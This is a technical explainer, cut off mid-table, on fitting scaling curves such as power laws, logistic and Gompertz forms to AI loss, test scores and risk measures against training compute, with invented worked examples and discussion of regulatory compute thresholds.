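# Functional forms for fitting AI capability and risk curves against training compute

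## What is plotted against training compute

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called its parameters, until the model does well on its training data. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute, written C. Models with more training compute have generally predicted text better and scored higher on tests, and some of the abilities they gain are dangerous. Researchers plot some measurement of each model against its training compute and fit a curve through the points. The functional form is the family that curve comes from, such as straight lines, power laws or S-shaped curves. Curves from two families can fit the same points equally well and still give different predictions for a model with ten times the training compute of any in the data.

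### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of operations used in training, not the number per second. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 processor, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. Running at that rate for a week, it would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

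For a language model, the total follows from two numbers that many developers publish, the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D (a token is a word or a piece of one). The usual approximation is

C ≈ 6ND

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train such a model on one token. The forward pass takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass, which calculates the corrections to the parameters, takes about four. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

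The alternative is to calculate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of processors, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that peak they achieved (utilisation). In another of the Commission's examples, 200,000 processor-hours at a peak of 300 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation give about 10²³ FLOP. Utilisation is the least certain of these inputs. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report on its own language models, uses utilisation rates measured stage by stage and puts the larger model at 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 2.2 times the figure under a flat assumption of 30%. The Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30%. A developer can achieve this from its own records, but outsiders who estimate the compute of closed models can be much further off.

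Sources also disagree somewhat about which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main run on a large body of text, because scaling research is based on it and because later fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. That figure dates from 2024, before developers began using large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning on reasoning models. For its systemic-risk threshold, the European Commission counts nearly all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic data, even samples the developer discarded. In a dataset that mixes the two conventions, some points will be slightly misplaced along the compute axis.

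### A logarithmic axis, and effective compute

The training compute of the largest models grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). On a linear axis, nearly all of these models would be crowded against the left edge. Researchers therefore plot the logarithm of compute, z = log₁₀ C, so that each unit is a tenfold increase, or decade. The Commission's 3.8-billion-parameter model is at z = 22.9, and the 350-million-fold range spans about 8.5 units.

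Besides being convenient, the logarithm is useful because measured ability tends to rise in a nearly straight line against z within a family of models built the same way. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that such lines accounted for more than 90% of the variation in a general ability score within each family that had a consistent training recipe. Errors in compute are also usually proportional, and the logarithm turns them into shifts of constant size. For example, the factor of 2.2 in the Thomson estimate is a shift of 0.34 units anywhere on the axis.

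Training compute C doesn't account for the quality of the training method. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations, so a newer model tends to outperform an older one with the same C. Effective compute is meant to correct for this. It is the amount of compute that a reference method would have needed to reach the same performance. For example, if a new method uses 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a result for which the reference method needed 4 × 10²⁴, the new model's effective compute is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and its point moves 0.6 units to the right on a log₁₀ axis.

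The size of the correction depends on which performance measure is used, and Heim and Koessler report no agreement on that choice. They recommend that regulators keep using raw operations for now. Effective compute also calls for caution in curve fitting, because anyone who calculates it from test accuracy and then plots test accuracy against it has partly determined the curve's shape in advance.

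### Vertical axes and their limits

The measurement on the vertical axis matters for the choice of curve mainly because of where it has to stop.

Loss, the measure closest to training itself, is the penalty a language model incurs for predicting the next token badly in text it has not seen. It falls as compute rises but cannot reach zero, since no predictor could foresee everything a writer will put next. One common formula is L(C) = c/C^γ + h, where C is compute and h is the floor, whose value nobody knows. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the newest models, all measured on OpenAI's own code. He warned that progress in loss will seem to slow near the floor even if the models keep getting smarter. The post gives no compute figures, so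 it does not supply a curve of loss against compute.

Loss has other drawbacks as a measure of capability. Reasoning in writing before answering makes a model far more capable without changing its loss. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored close to GPT-4 on OpenAI's chart, although it came out almost three years later. Scores also depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 Base model, which scored 0.819, with OpenAI's models only because Microsoft had the same tokenizer and permission to use the same test data.

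Accuracy, the share of test questions answered correctly, has a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit on a four-choice test is 25%, the score expected from random guessing. The upper limit is 100%, or somewhat less if the answer key contains mistakes. Near either limit, models of different ability get almost the same score, because very weak models are all guessing and very strong ones all miss the same few faulty questions.

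Latent ability scores can avoid the ceiling on test scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale with no upper limit. It assumes that a model's score on a test is an S-shaped function of the model's ability minus the test's difficulty. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, and the researchers set both using one commonsense test, WinoGrande. GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. That difference can be compared with other differences on the scale, but it would be wrong to call GPT-5 "66% more able", because the zero is arbitrary. Ruan and colleagues instead calculate ability as a weighted sum of test scores, which is bounded because each test score is bounded.

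Risk measures differ in their ranges. In a persuasion experiment, people might rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model, and the result is the average change in points. This change can be negative, and its upper limit depends on where people start, because someone at 70 can move up by at most 30. The rate of a harmful behaviour, such as the share of trials in which a model lies, runs from 0 to 100% and has no floor set by random guessing.

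It is unclear whether a risk measure should rise or fall with training compute. Heim and Koessler note that more capable models could do more damage if misused but are also more accurate and harder to trick, and that there isn't enough data to tell which effect is larger. On some ordinary tests, larger models did worse than smaller ones, and on some of those tests, scores improved again with still larger models. Heim and Koessler also describe compute as imperfectly correlated with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. We should therefore expect a plot of risk against compute to be more scattered than a plot of loss, and less likely to be a simple rising curve.

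### Where the points come from

The cleanest data come from a model ladder, a set of models that one developer trains by one recipe at increasing scale. The models differ in little except size and data, so the trend is easy to attribute to compute. But ladders are short, and Ruan and colleagues put the usual number of models in an open family at three to five. A curve fitted to a ladder also holds only for that recipe.

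Observational data are scores collected from models that different developers trained in different ways. Ruan and colleagues assembled 77 models from 21 families, which together cover a much wider range of compute than any one ladder. But families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, and the newer ones tend to have both more compute and better training recipes. A single curve fitted to the pooled points will therefore be too steep as an estimate of the effect of compute alone, because it includes some of the improvement that came from better recipes.

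A plot often has only 10 to 30 points, even though hundreds of models exist. Training models at larger scales quickly gets expensive, since each tenfold increase in compute costs roughly ten times as much as the one before. For many released models, nobody outside the company knows the training compute with confidence. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP, with another 126 that might be. Most models also lack scores on most tests. Ho and colleagues covered 179 models and 38 tests, which could have produced 6,802 scores, but they had 1,324. That is about 35 per test, before dropping models whose compute is unknown or whose scores are stuck at the floor or ceiling. Risk experiments provide even fewer points if each model needs its own group of human participants.

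Ruan and colleagues think 10 to 20 well-chosen models can be enough for their method. But almost any curve can look like a better fit when the sample is small. Ho and colleagues compared scores on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, with a separate measure of capability. A straight line explained 97% of the variation, compared with 85% for their own combined scale. They attribute the higher figure to having only about ten data points.

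### An invented example

The example below uses eight invented models with invented scores on a four-choice test. We therefore know the true curve and can measure exactly how wrong a fitted curve is, which we can't do with real models.

| z | 21 | 21.5 | 22 | 22.5 | 23 | 23.5 | 24 | 24.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 27.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 | 42.2 | 54.4 | 68.2 | 79.8 | 87.2 |

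The scores come, rounded to one decimal place, from

score = 25 + 70 / (1 + exp(−1.6(z − 23.2)))

This is a logistic curve with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 95%. It is steepest at z = 23.2, where the score is 60% and rising by 28 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. The curve's values are also known beyond the data (91.3% at z = 25 and 94.2% at z = 26), so the error of any fitted form can be measured there too.

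The example favours the logistic form because the true curve is itself logistic. It also has no noise, unlike real scores. It can show how a straight line or a spline goes wrong when the true curve is S-shaped, but it can't show that real scores follow such a curve.

### Three uses of a curve

People fit these curves for different purposes, and the best form for one may be a poor choice for another.

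A description summarises what happened over the range of the data. The invented scores rose by 60.2 points over 3.5 decades, or about 17 points per decade. For some purposes that simple summary is enough, even though the scores rose by 2.3 points over the first half-decade and by 13.8 between z = 23 and z = 23.5.

Interpolation means estimating the score of a model whose compute lies between those of models already tested. Even a simple method can be accurate because there are known scores on both sides. In the example, the true value at z = 23.25 is 61.4%, and averaging the two nearest scores gives 61.3%. A flexible curve that follows the points closely will also do well.

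Extrapolation, prediction above the largest model in the fit, is much harder than interpolation because all the data lie on one side and the prediction depends more on the functional form. Someone who tested only the four smallest models would see gains of 2.3, 4.7 and 8.2 points and might reasonably conclude that progress was speeding up. The four largest models, which lie on the same curve, give gains of 13.8, 11.6 and 7.4 points, which look like a slowdown. A flexible form can fit either group very closely and still give no useful predictions beyond it, whereas a stiffer form with the right limits may fit slightly worse but predict much better.

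### What regulators need from the curve

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a decision rule that compares a quantity, such as training compute, with a value, such as 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers above that value face more scrutiny. A compute threshold appears on the graph as a vertical line. The European Union sets its threshold for "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ FLOP, though a provider may argue that its model should not be classified as posing such risk, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. A US executive order that is no longer in force used 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold for reporting duties. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four proposals for international agreements that would prohibit training above a fixed level, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

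Whether any of these is a sensible threshold depends on the shape of the curve. If capability rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute, no point on the axis is special, and the regulator is deciding how much capability to let through without a closer look. If the curve is S-shaped, a threshold at the foot of the steep part catches models before they gain the dangerous ability, while one near the top catches them after most of that ability is in circulation. A regulator might also start from a level of risk it will not accept and work backwards to the compute at which models reach it, but different functional forms can give very different values for that compute.

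None of this makes compute a good measure of danger by itself. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as a first filter before proper evaluation. *Beyond Training* (2026) takes a similar view, noting that training thresholds leave out the compute used when people run a model. The threshold also needs to change over time. Better training methods are a reason to lower it, since they shift the whole curve to the left, and evidence that the models above it are harmless is a reason to raise it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the European threshold dated from 2023, that tens of models were likely to pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

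## Log-linear and power-law forms

The two simplest curves in use are the log-linear form, y = a + bz, and the power law with a floor, L = E + AC^(−α). Researchers mostly use the first for test scores and other measures of ability, and the second for loss. Both have few enough parameters to fit to a handful of models, and both become straight lines on the right axes.

### Equal gains per decade

The log-linear form is y = a + bz, where y is the metric and z is log₁₀ C, with training compute C measured in FLOP. The constant a is the line's height at a single FLOP (z = 0), which is far below the range of the data, so the height at a level of compute within that range is more useful to report. Each tenfold increase in compute adds b to the metric, and each doubling adds about 0.30b, because log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30.

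Suppose a score rises by 20 points per decade. Going from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP takes an extra 9 × 10²² FLOP and gains 20 points. Going from 10²³ to 10²⁴ gains another 20 points but takes ten times as many extra operations. The gain per decade is constant, while the gain per FLOP falls in proportion to compute:

dy/dC = b / (C ln 10) ≈ 0.43b / C

An extra 10²² FLOP adds 6 points for a developer who has already used 10²² FLOP, but less than 0.1 points for one who has used 10²⁴. If developers multiply their compute by the same factor every year, however, they gain the same number of points every year. So someone who says that scaling has sharply diminishing returns and someone who says that progress is steady may be describing the same log-linear fit.

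### Equal proportional cuts per decade

In the power law, E is the irreducible loss, the floor that no amount of compute removes. The rest, L − E, is the reducible loss. Taking logarithms of the reducible loss gives

log₁₀(L − E) = log₁₀ A − αz

The power law L − E ∝ C^(−α), where L is the loss, E is the irreducible loss and C is training compute, is a straight line with slope −α when log(L − E) is plotted against log C. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss, L − E, by 10^(−α). With an exponent of 0.05, the reducible loss falls by 11% per tenfold increase, and halving it takes about a million times as much compute. With an exponent of 0.154, it falls by 30%, and halving it takes about 90 times as much.

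Many published plots show log L instead, because nobody knows E in advance. On those axes the curve bends and flattens out, since its local slope is

α(L − E) / L

With α = 0.15, the log-log slope is 0.075 when the loss is twice the floor and 0.014 when it is 10% above the floor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) makes this point about the common practice of fitting a straight line to loss on log-log axes. In its example, which plots loss against parameter count for six Pythia models, leaving out the floor changed the fitted exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the mean squared error almost ten times as large.

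### The Kaplan and Hoffmann laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted their loss with power laws that had no floor. The exponents were 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for training tokens and 0.050 for compute. The compute law assumes a model of the best size for its budget, and it held over eight orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues saw no levelling off but noted that the loss had to level off before it reached zero.

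When the exponent is small, a power law is hard to distinguish from a log-linear curve. Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives a loss of 2.66 at one petaflop-day (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP), then 2.37, 2.11 and 1.88 after each further tenfold increase in compute. The successive drops are 0.29, 0.26 and 0.23. A straight line against the logarithm of compute could therefore fit data spanning only two of those tenfold increases with little visible error.

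Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. Their formula, often called the Chinchilla law after the model they built to test it, has a floor and separate terms for parameters N and tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E should correspond to the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that remains even for an ideal predictor. The second term is the cost of having a finite model and the third is the cost of finite training. Since C ≈ 6ND, a developer with a fixed budget has to trade one against the other. At the best split, both terms shrink at the same rate as the budget grows, which leaves a power law in compute alone:

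L − E ∝ C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β)

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which surveys published exponents, gives E = 1.69 and γ ≈ 0.154 for this law. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes the fitted constants.

Exponents from fits with and without a floor are not comparable. Hoffmann's exponent of 0.154 applies to the reducible loss and Kaplan's 0.050 to the whole loss, so the larger exponent does not imply much faster progress. At a loss of 2.5, with a floor of 1.69, the local slope of Hoffmann's curve on a log-log plot is 0.154 × (2.5 − 1.69)/2.5, or about 0.05. The close match with Kaplan's exponent is partly luck, because the two teams used different text and tokenizers.

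The teams disagreed about how to divide compute between model size and data. For tenfold more compute, Kaplan's results imply a model 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times more data, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues would increase both equally, by about 3.2 times. Their three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for model size against compute. They then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but with four times the data, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Because the two models used the same compute but performed differently, a single curve in C holds only for models that split their compute in the same way.

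*Logarithmic-time Schedules* reports that OpenAI also fitted a power law with a floor to models that used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on an internal codebase. This extrapolation was within one developer's own training programme.

### The trade-off between E and α

Over a short range of compute, many pairs of E and α fit almost equally well. Suppose the true curve has E = 1.7 and α = 0.150, and someone has trained models only between z = 21 and z = 22. The table compares the true curve with two others that pass through the same end points.

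| E | α | z = 21 | z = 21.5 | z = 22 | z = 23 | z = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 0.150 | 2.500 | 2.373 | 2.266 | 2.101 | 1.901 |
| 1.2 | 0.086 | 2.500 | 2.377 | 2.266 | 2.075 | 1.789 |
| 0 | 0.043 | 2.500 | 2.380 | 2.266 | 2.055 | 1.688 |

Within the range of the data, the curves differ by at most 0.007, or 0.3% of the loss, even though the largest exponent is 3.5 times the smallest. Three orders of magnitude beyond the largest compute in the data, they differ by 0.21.

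The floor E can be inferred only from how quickly the drops in loss get smaller. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) uses this to get a first estimate of the exponent α. With three models equally spaced in z, subtracting neighbouring losses removes E, and the ratio of the two drops gives α. In the top row, the drops are 0.127 and 0.107 over half a decade each. Their ratio is 0.84, so α is −log₁₀(0.84)/0.5 ≈ 0.15. But if the middle loss were 0.005 too high, the estimate of α would fall to 0.075 and the estimate of E would fall from 1.7 to about 1.0. In Zhao and Ren's analysis, doubling a small spacing cuts the variance of the estimated exponent by a factor of about 16.

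In fits to real data, the exponent also depends on the assumed floor E, which the data may barely constrain. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) compares ways of building models that handle images and text, using six points per system over about a tenfold range of compute. Lowering the assumed floor lowered every fitted exponent. With the floor at 5% of its fitted value, one design's exponent for multimodal data was still about twice its exponent for text (0.144 against 0.073), so the ordering didn't change. In *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of particle-physics models, the fitted floor could lie anywhere from 0 to about 0.2 with a negligible change in fit. A fitted E is therefore not a measurement of the entropy of the data unless some of the models get close to the floor.

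### Skaling and tests on held-out runs

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla law describes Hoffmann's full dataset well but does worse as a forecast, with errors that grow as the gap in compute between the fitted and held-out runs widens. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, a paper from Meta published in August, blame the way the law combines N and D. Because it adds separate terms, the benefit of a larger model does not depend on how much data it sees. In their measurements it did, and increasing both together lowered the loss by more than the sum of the separate effects. Their formula adds one parameter, k:

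L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

Setting k = 1 gives back the Chinchilla law. On their two main datasets the fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45.

The test most relevant to compute curves used Farseer, a public collection of 404 training runs. The runs were sorted into 14 groups, each with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. The eight highest-compute runs in each group were held out, and every law was fitted to the rest. The average error on the 112 held-out runs was 2.34% for the Chinchilla law and 0.60% for Skaling. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) instead held out the highest-compute tenth of the Farseer runs and got a similar error for the Chinchilla law, about 2.2%.

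Because loss changes slowly with compute, a 2.3% error in loss is equivalent to misjudging compute by a factor of about 1.6 where the local slope is 0.05.

Videau and colleagues also fitted a plain power law in compute, L = E + AC^(−α), separately to each group. Its average error was 0.99%, less than half that of the Chinchilla law, and in the groups with near-optimal token ratios it did slightly better than Skaling (0.77% against 0.88%). These results are good evidence for the power law when a developer keeps to one recipe and one token ratio. The power law can't predict the effect of changing that ratio, which Skaling is designed to do.

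Skaling's advantage also depends on the data. On seven much larger Farseer runs, its error was 2.31%, barely lower than the Chinchilla law's 2.46%. On Meta's own runs the gap was large, 0.70% against 5.17%, but that test included only three models. On Hoffmann's original data the two laws were about equally accurate.

Skaling makes the meaning of E, the fitted loss floor, even less certain. On the Farseer data, E fell from 0.45 under the Chinchilla law to 0.03 under Skaling. Videau and colleagues do not conclude that the true floor is almost zero, because none of their runs is large enough for the loss to level off, and k and E can each account for the same flattening.

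### Why finite budgets depart from the line

Even with the correct floor subtracted, the reducible loss may not follow a single power law. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed slight curvature in their plot of the best loss against compute, and Zhao and Ren offer a mathematical account of how such curvature could arise.

Some explanations of power-law scaling treat the task as a long list of patterns, in decreasing order of their contribution to the loss. A network with N parameters captures the patterns above some cutoff, which moves down the list as N grows. Summing the contributions of the remaining patterns gives a leading power of N plus corrections that shrink faster. For an extremely large network, only the leading power matters, so the log-log plot of reducible loss follows the straight asymptotic line. At practical sizes, the corrections still matter. They can have opposite signs, so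 the local slope may rise above its final value before it settles.

Mixed training data can also bend the curve. Web text, code and mathematics may each have their own exponent, and the fast-learning kinds soon contribute little to the remaining loss. As an invented illustration in terms of compute, let the reducible loss be

0.5 × 10^(−0.3x) + 0.3 × 10^(−0.1x)

where x is the number of decades above the smallest model. The local slope starts at 0.225, the average of the two exponents weighted by the size of their terms, and falls to 0.14 after four decades. Someone who extended the initial slope would predict a reducible loss of 0.10, when the true value is 0.15.

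This theory assumes an idealised form of regression, so it shows how curvature could arise, but not that it arises this way in real models. It also doesn't justify fitting all the extra terms. Over a narrow range, powers with similar exponents have nearly the same shape, so a large positive coefficient on one can cancel a large negative coefficient on another. Small errors in the data then cause large errors in the fitted coefficients.

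Zhao and Ren tested this on Pythia, again using parameter count rather than compute. They fitted the five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, then predicted the LAMBADA loss of the three models with 2.8 to 12 billion. LAMBADA is a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

| Fitted curve | Error on fitted models | Error on larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, no floor | 4.7% | 21.98% |
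| Power law with floor | 2.7% | 5.89% |
| Five-term expansion | 2.1% | 33.4% |

The most complicated curve fitted the data most closely but made the worst predictions. On a second version of Pythia, trained on text with duplicates removed, the best curve kept its rank, but its error was 10.22%. Each fit used only five models, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but including a floor clearly helped in both cases.

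### A straight line through the invented scores

For the invented four-choice test, least squares picks the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals. Its slope is

b = Σ(z − z̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(z − z̄)² = 197.2 / 10.5 ≈ 18.8

where z̄ and ȳ are the averages. The line rises by 18.8 points per decade and passes through the average point, 52.8% at z = 22.75.

| z | 21 | 21.5 | 22 | 22.5 | 23 | 23.5 | 24 | 24.5 |
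|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 27.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 | 42.2 | 54.4 | 68.2 | 79.8 | 87.2 |
| Line (%) | 19.9 | 29.3 | 38.7 | 48.1 | 57.5 | 66.8 | 76.2 | 85.6 |
| Residual | +7.1 | 0.0 | −4.7 | −5.9 | −3.1 | +1.4 | +3.6 | +1.6 |

At z = 21 the line predicts a score of 19.9%, below the 25% that a model would get by guessing, even though it accounts for 96.5% of the variation in the scores, which many people would take as a good fit. The residuals also come in runs, with three negative values in the middle followed by three positive ones. The example has no noise, so all of this error comes from using the wrong shape.

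Beyond the data, the line gives 95.0% at z = 25, where the true value is 91.3%. It passes 100% at about z = 25.3 and reaches 113.8% at z = 26, almost 20 points too high. A squared term in z would let the line bend, but would not give it a floor or a ceiling.

### Where a straight line is defensible

A straight line works much better on the middle of this curve. Fitted only to the four models from z = 22.5 to z = 24, it comes within 0.7 points of every score. Their scores lie between roughly a quarter and three-quarters of the way from the floor to the ceiling. The slope there is 25.3 points per decade, well above the 18.8 for the full range, because the fit leaves out the flat parts of the curve. A report of "points per decade" for a bounded test should therefore give the range of scores used in the fit.

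A straight line is also reasonable for latent ability scores. If the scale has no upper limit, the line cannot give an impossible value. Ruan and colleagues found nearly straight lines within model families, which is some evidence for this shape, although their score is bounded. The line may not continue beyond the range of the data.

A straight line against z summarizes loss reasonably well over a short range, as long as the losses are well above the floor. In the first row of the table of floors, a line through the losses at z = 21 and z = 22 would reach the floor of 1.7 at about z = 24.4, where the true loss is still 1.95. Even the power law fails for very small models. Bryant and Liu point out that its predicted loss rises without limit as training approaches zero, whereas a model that has learned nothing and treats every token as equally likely has a finite loss, about 10.4 for a vocabulary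 of 32,000 tokens.

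## Logistic and other curves with a floor and a ceiling

A straight line runs past 100% because it has no limits. A logistic curve has two:

y = f + L / (1 + exp(−k(z − m)))

Here f is the floor and L is the distance from floor to ceiling, so the ceiling is f + L. (In the previous section, L was the loss.) The midpoint m is the log compute at which the score is halfway between floor and ceiling, and the steepness k sets how quickly the score rises from one to the other. In the invented example, f = 25, L = 70, m = 23.2 and k = 1.6.

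The curve is steepest at the midpoint, where its slope is kL/4. Going from 10% to 90% of the way up takes 4.4/k decades, or about 2.7 in the example. The curve is symmetric, so it slows down near the ceiling the same way it sped up near the floor.

Ho and colleagues use a logistic curve to link ability to test scores. They assume that accuracy rises roughly in line with ability unless the test is far too easy or far too hard. In their model, the steepness of the curve depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If all the questions are about equally hard, models go from failing most of them to passing most of them over a short range of ability.

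### The same curve in raw compute

Substituting z = log₁₀ C turns the logistic into

y = f + L / (1 + (C_m/C)^h), where h = k / ln 10 ≈ 0.43k

and C_m is the compute at the midpoint. This is the Hill or log-logistic curve, which pharmacologists use for the response to a dose and which researchers have also fitted to persuasion data. In the example, C_m is 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP and h is 0.69. A paper that reports an exponent of 0.69 and one that reports a steepness of 1.6 may therefore have fitted exactly the same curve.

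Far above the midpoint, the gap to the ceiling is approximately L(C_m/C)^h, a power law. Each tenfold increase in compute divides the remaining gap by nearly e^k, which is about 5 in the example. The score is 3.7 points below the ceiling at z = 25 and 0.8 points below at z = 26. A score can therefore look flat while the rate of avoidable errors keeps falling by the same factor with each tenfold increase.

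Whether the ceiling matters depends on how the AI is used. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares two software engineers. One checks the AI's code at regular intervals and wants each piece to be correct, so the benefit stops growing at 100%. The other wants the AI to work alone for as long as possible with a tolerable error rate, and keeps benefiting as errors become rarer.

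### Gompertz and other asymmetric curves

Real scores need not be symmetric. The Gompertz curve is

y = f + L exp(−exp(−k(z − m)))

The Gompertz curve leaves the floor abruptly and approaches the ceiling slowly. It is steepest at z = m, where the score is about 37% (1/e) of the way from floor to ceiling, compared with 50% for the logistic.

Fogelson and colleagues show how a Gompertz curve could arise from the power law for loss. If the reducible loss per token is AC^(−α), the probability of getting one token right is roughly exp(−AC^(−α)). An answer that needs T correct tokens in a row then has probability

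exp(−T A C^(−α))

which is a Gompertz curve in z with floor 0, ceiling 1 and k = α ln 10. The derivation treats the tokens as independent and ignores the irreducible loss.

It also predicts a very slow climb. With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.154, going from 10% to 90% accuracy would take nearly nine orders of magnitude more compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found the same form by experiment, but with faster climbs. Their exponents for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, work out at between 0.33 and 0.41 in compute, so the same climb would take three to four orders of magnitude. The shape may therefore carry over from loss to accuracy, but the exponent has to be estimated from accuracy on the test itself.

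Krajewski and colleagues at Apple trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted the curve separately to each of 12 tests, keeping the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed. They used runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was about 2 percentage points, but the error on GSM8K reached 5.6 points.

Good predictions over such a short distance don't show that the Gompertz is the right S-curve. *EdgeBench* (2026) compared several S-curves on AI agents' average scores across 134 tasks, plotted against the time an agent spends working on a task rather than training compute. The typical error was 0.390 points for the logistic in log time, 0.402 for the Gompertz and between those two for a curve based on the normal distribution. A straight line, with one parameter fewer, had an error of 0.717. The S-curves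 clearly fit better than the straight line, but they fit almost equally well.

The choice of curve matters more for extrapolation. A Gompertz curve with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, fitted to the first five invented scores, stays within 1.2 points of each score and predicts about 80% at z = 24.5. A logistic with the same limits predicts about 90%.

### Log-odds and counts of correct answers

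To fit a logistic curve with known limits, first convert each score to the fraction of the way up, q = (y − f)/L. The log-odds of q are then a straight line in z:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = k(z − m)

Statisticians call this transformation the logit link. In the example, the log-odds rise by 0.8 from each model to the next. Standard logistic regression assumes limits of 0 and 100%, which is wrong for a four-choice test. With those limits, the log-odds of the invented scores rise by 0.11 between the first two models and by 0.61 between the sixth and seventh, so the points no longer lie on a straight line.

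Fitting a line to log-odds is risky when scores are noisy, because the transformation magnifies errors near the floor and ceiling. An extra point on the test changes the log-odds about seven times as much at a score of 27% as at the midpoint. The log-odds are undefined for scores below chance.

A binomial likelihood avoids both problems. If a model answers r of n questions correctly, and the curve gives it a probability p of answering a question correctly, the fit maximises

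Σ [r ln p + (n − r) ln(1 − p)]

over all the models. This accounts for the precision of each score. On a 500-question test, the standard error is 2.2 points at a score of 54% and 1.0 point at 95%. But the binomial covers only the luck of which questions are on the test. Models from different developers also differ in ways that compute doesn't explain, so error bars based on the binomial alone will be too narrow.

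### Where to put the floor and the ceiling

On a multiple-choice test, it usually makes sense to fix the floor at chance. Fitting it instead adds a parameter for a value that is already known, and lets noise in the weakest models' scores change the rest of the curve.

Chance accuracy can differ from one divided by the number of options. Krajewski and colleagues measured it by averaging the scores of ten tiny models, each trained with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. They got 29% on ARC-Easy, a science test whose questions mostly have four options, and 53% on PIQA, whose questions have two. They excluded scores less than 5 points above chance from the fit because these were too noisy. For tests with open-ended answers, they set the floor at zero.

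The ceiling is harder to set than the floor, because nobody knows in advance how many answers in the answer key are wrong. Krajewski and colleagues tried to estimate it by adding a constant to their formula. The estimated ceiling stayed at 100% for seven of the 12 tests and was 90% to 95% for three others, which they consider meaningful. They think the estimates of 78% for Winogrande and 51% for WebQS are unlikely to be correct, since the models' scores were still far from perfect.

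The curve with a 51% ceiling nevertheless predicted the scores of the larger WebQS models better. Its average error was 0.3 points, compared with 1.7 for the curve with a 100% ceiling, although the two fits also used different fitting methods. An extra parameter can help a curve follow a local bend without showing where scores will eventually level off. It is safer to estimate the ceiling by checking a sample of the questions for mistakes, and then test how much the forecast changes across the plausible range of ceilings.

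### Why early data can't locate the ceiling

Suppose someone has tested only the first five models in the invented example. They know the floor is 25%, but not that the ceiling is 95%. The table shows two logistic curves with wrong ceilings, each fitted with a straight line through the log-odds of the five scores.

| | z = 21 | z = 21.5 | z = 22 | z = 22.5 | z = 23 | z = 24.5 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
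| True score (%) | 27.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 | 42.2 | 54.4 | 87.2 |
| Ceiling 80% | 26.9 | 29.3 | 34.2 | 42.6 | 53.8 | 76.4 |
| Ceiling 100% | 27.0 | 29.3 | 33.9 | 42.1 | 54.6 | 90.6 |

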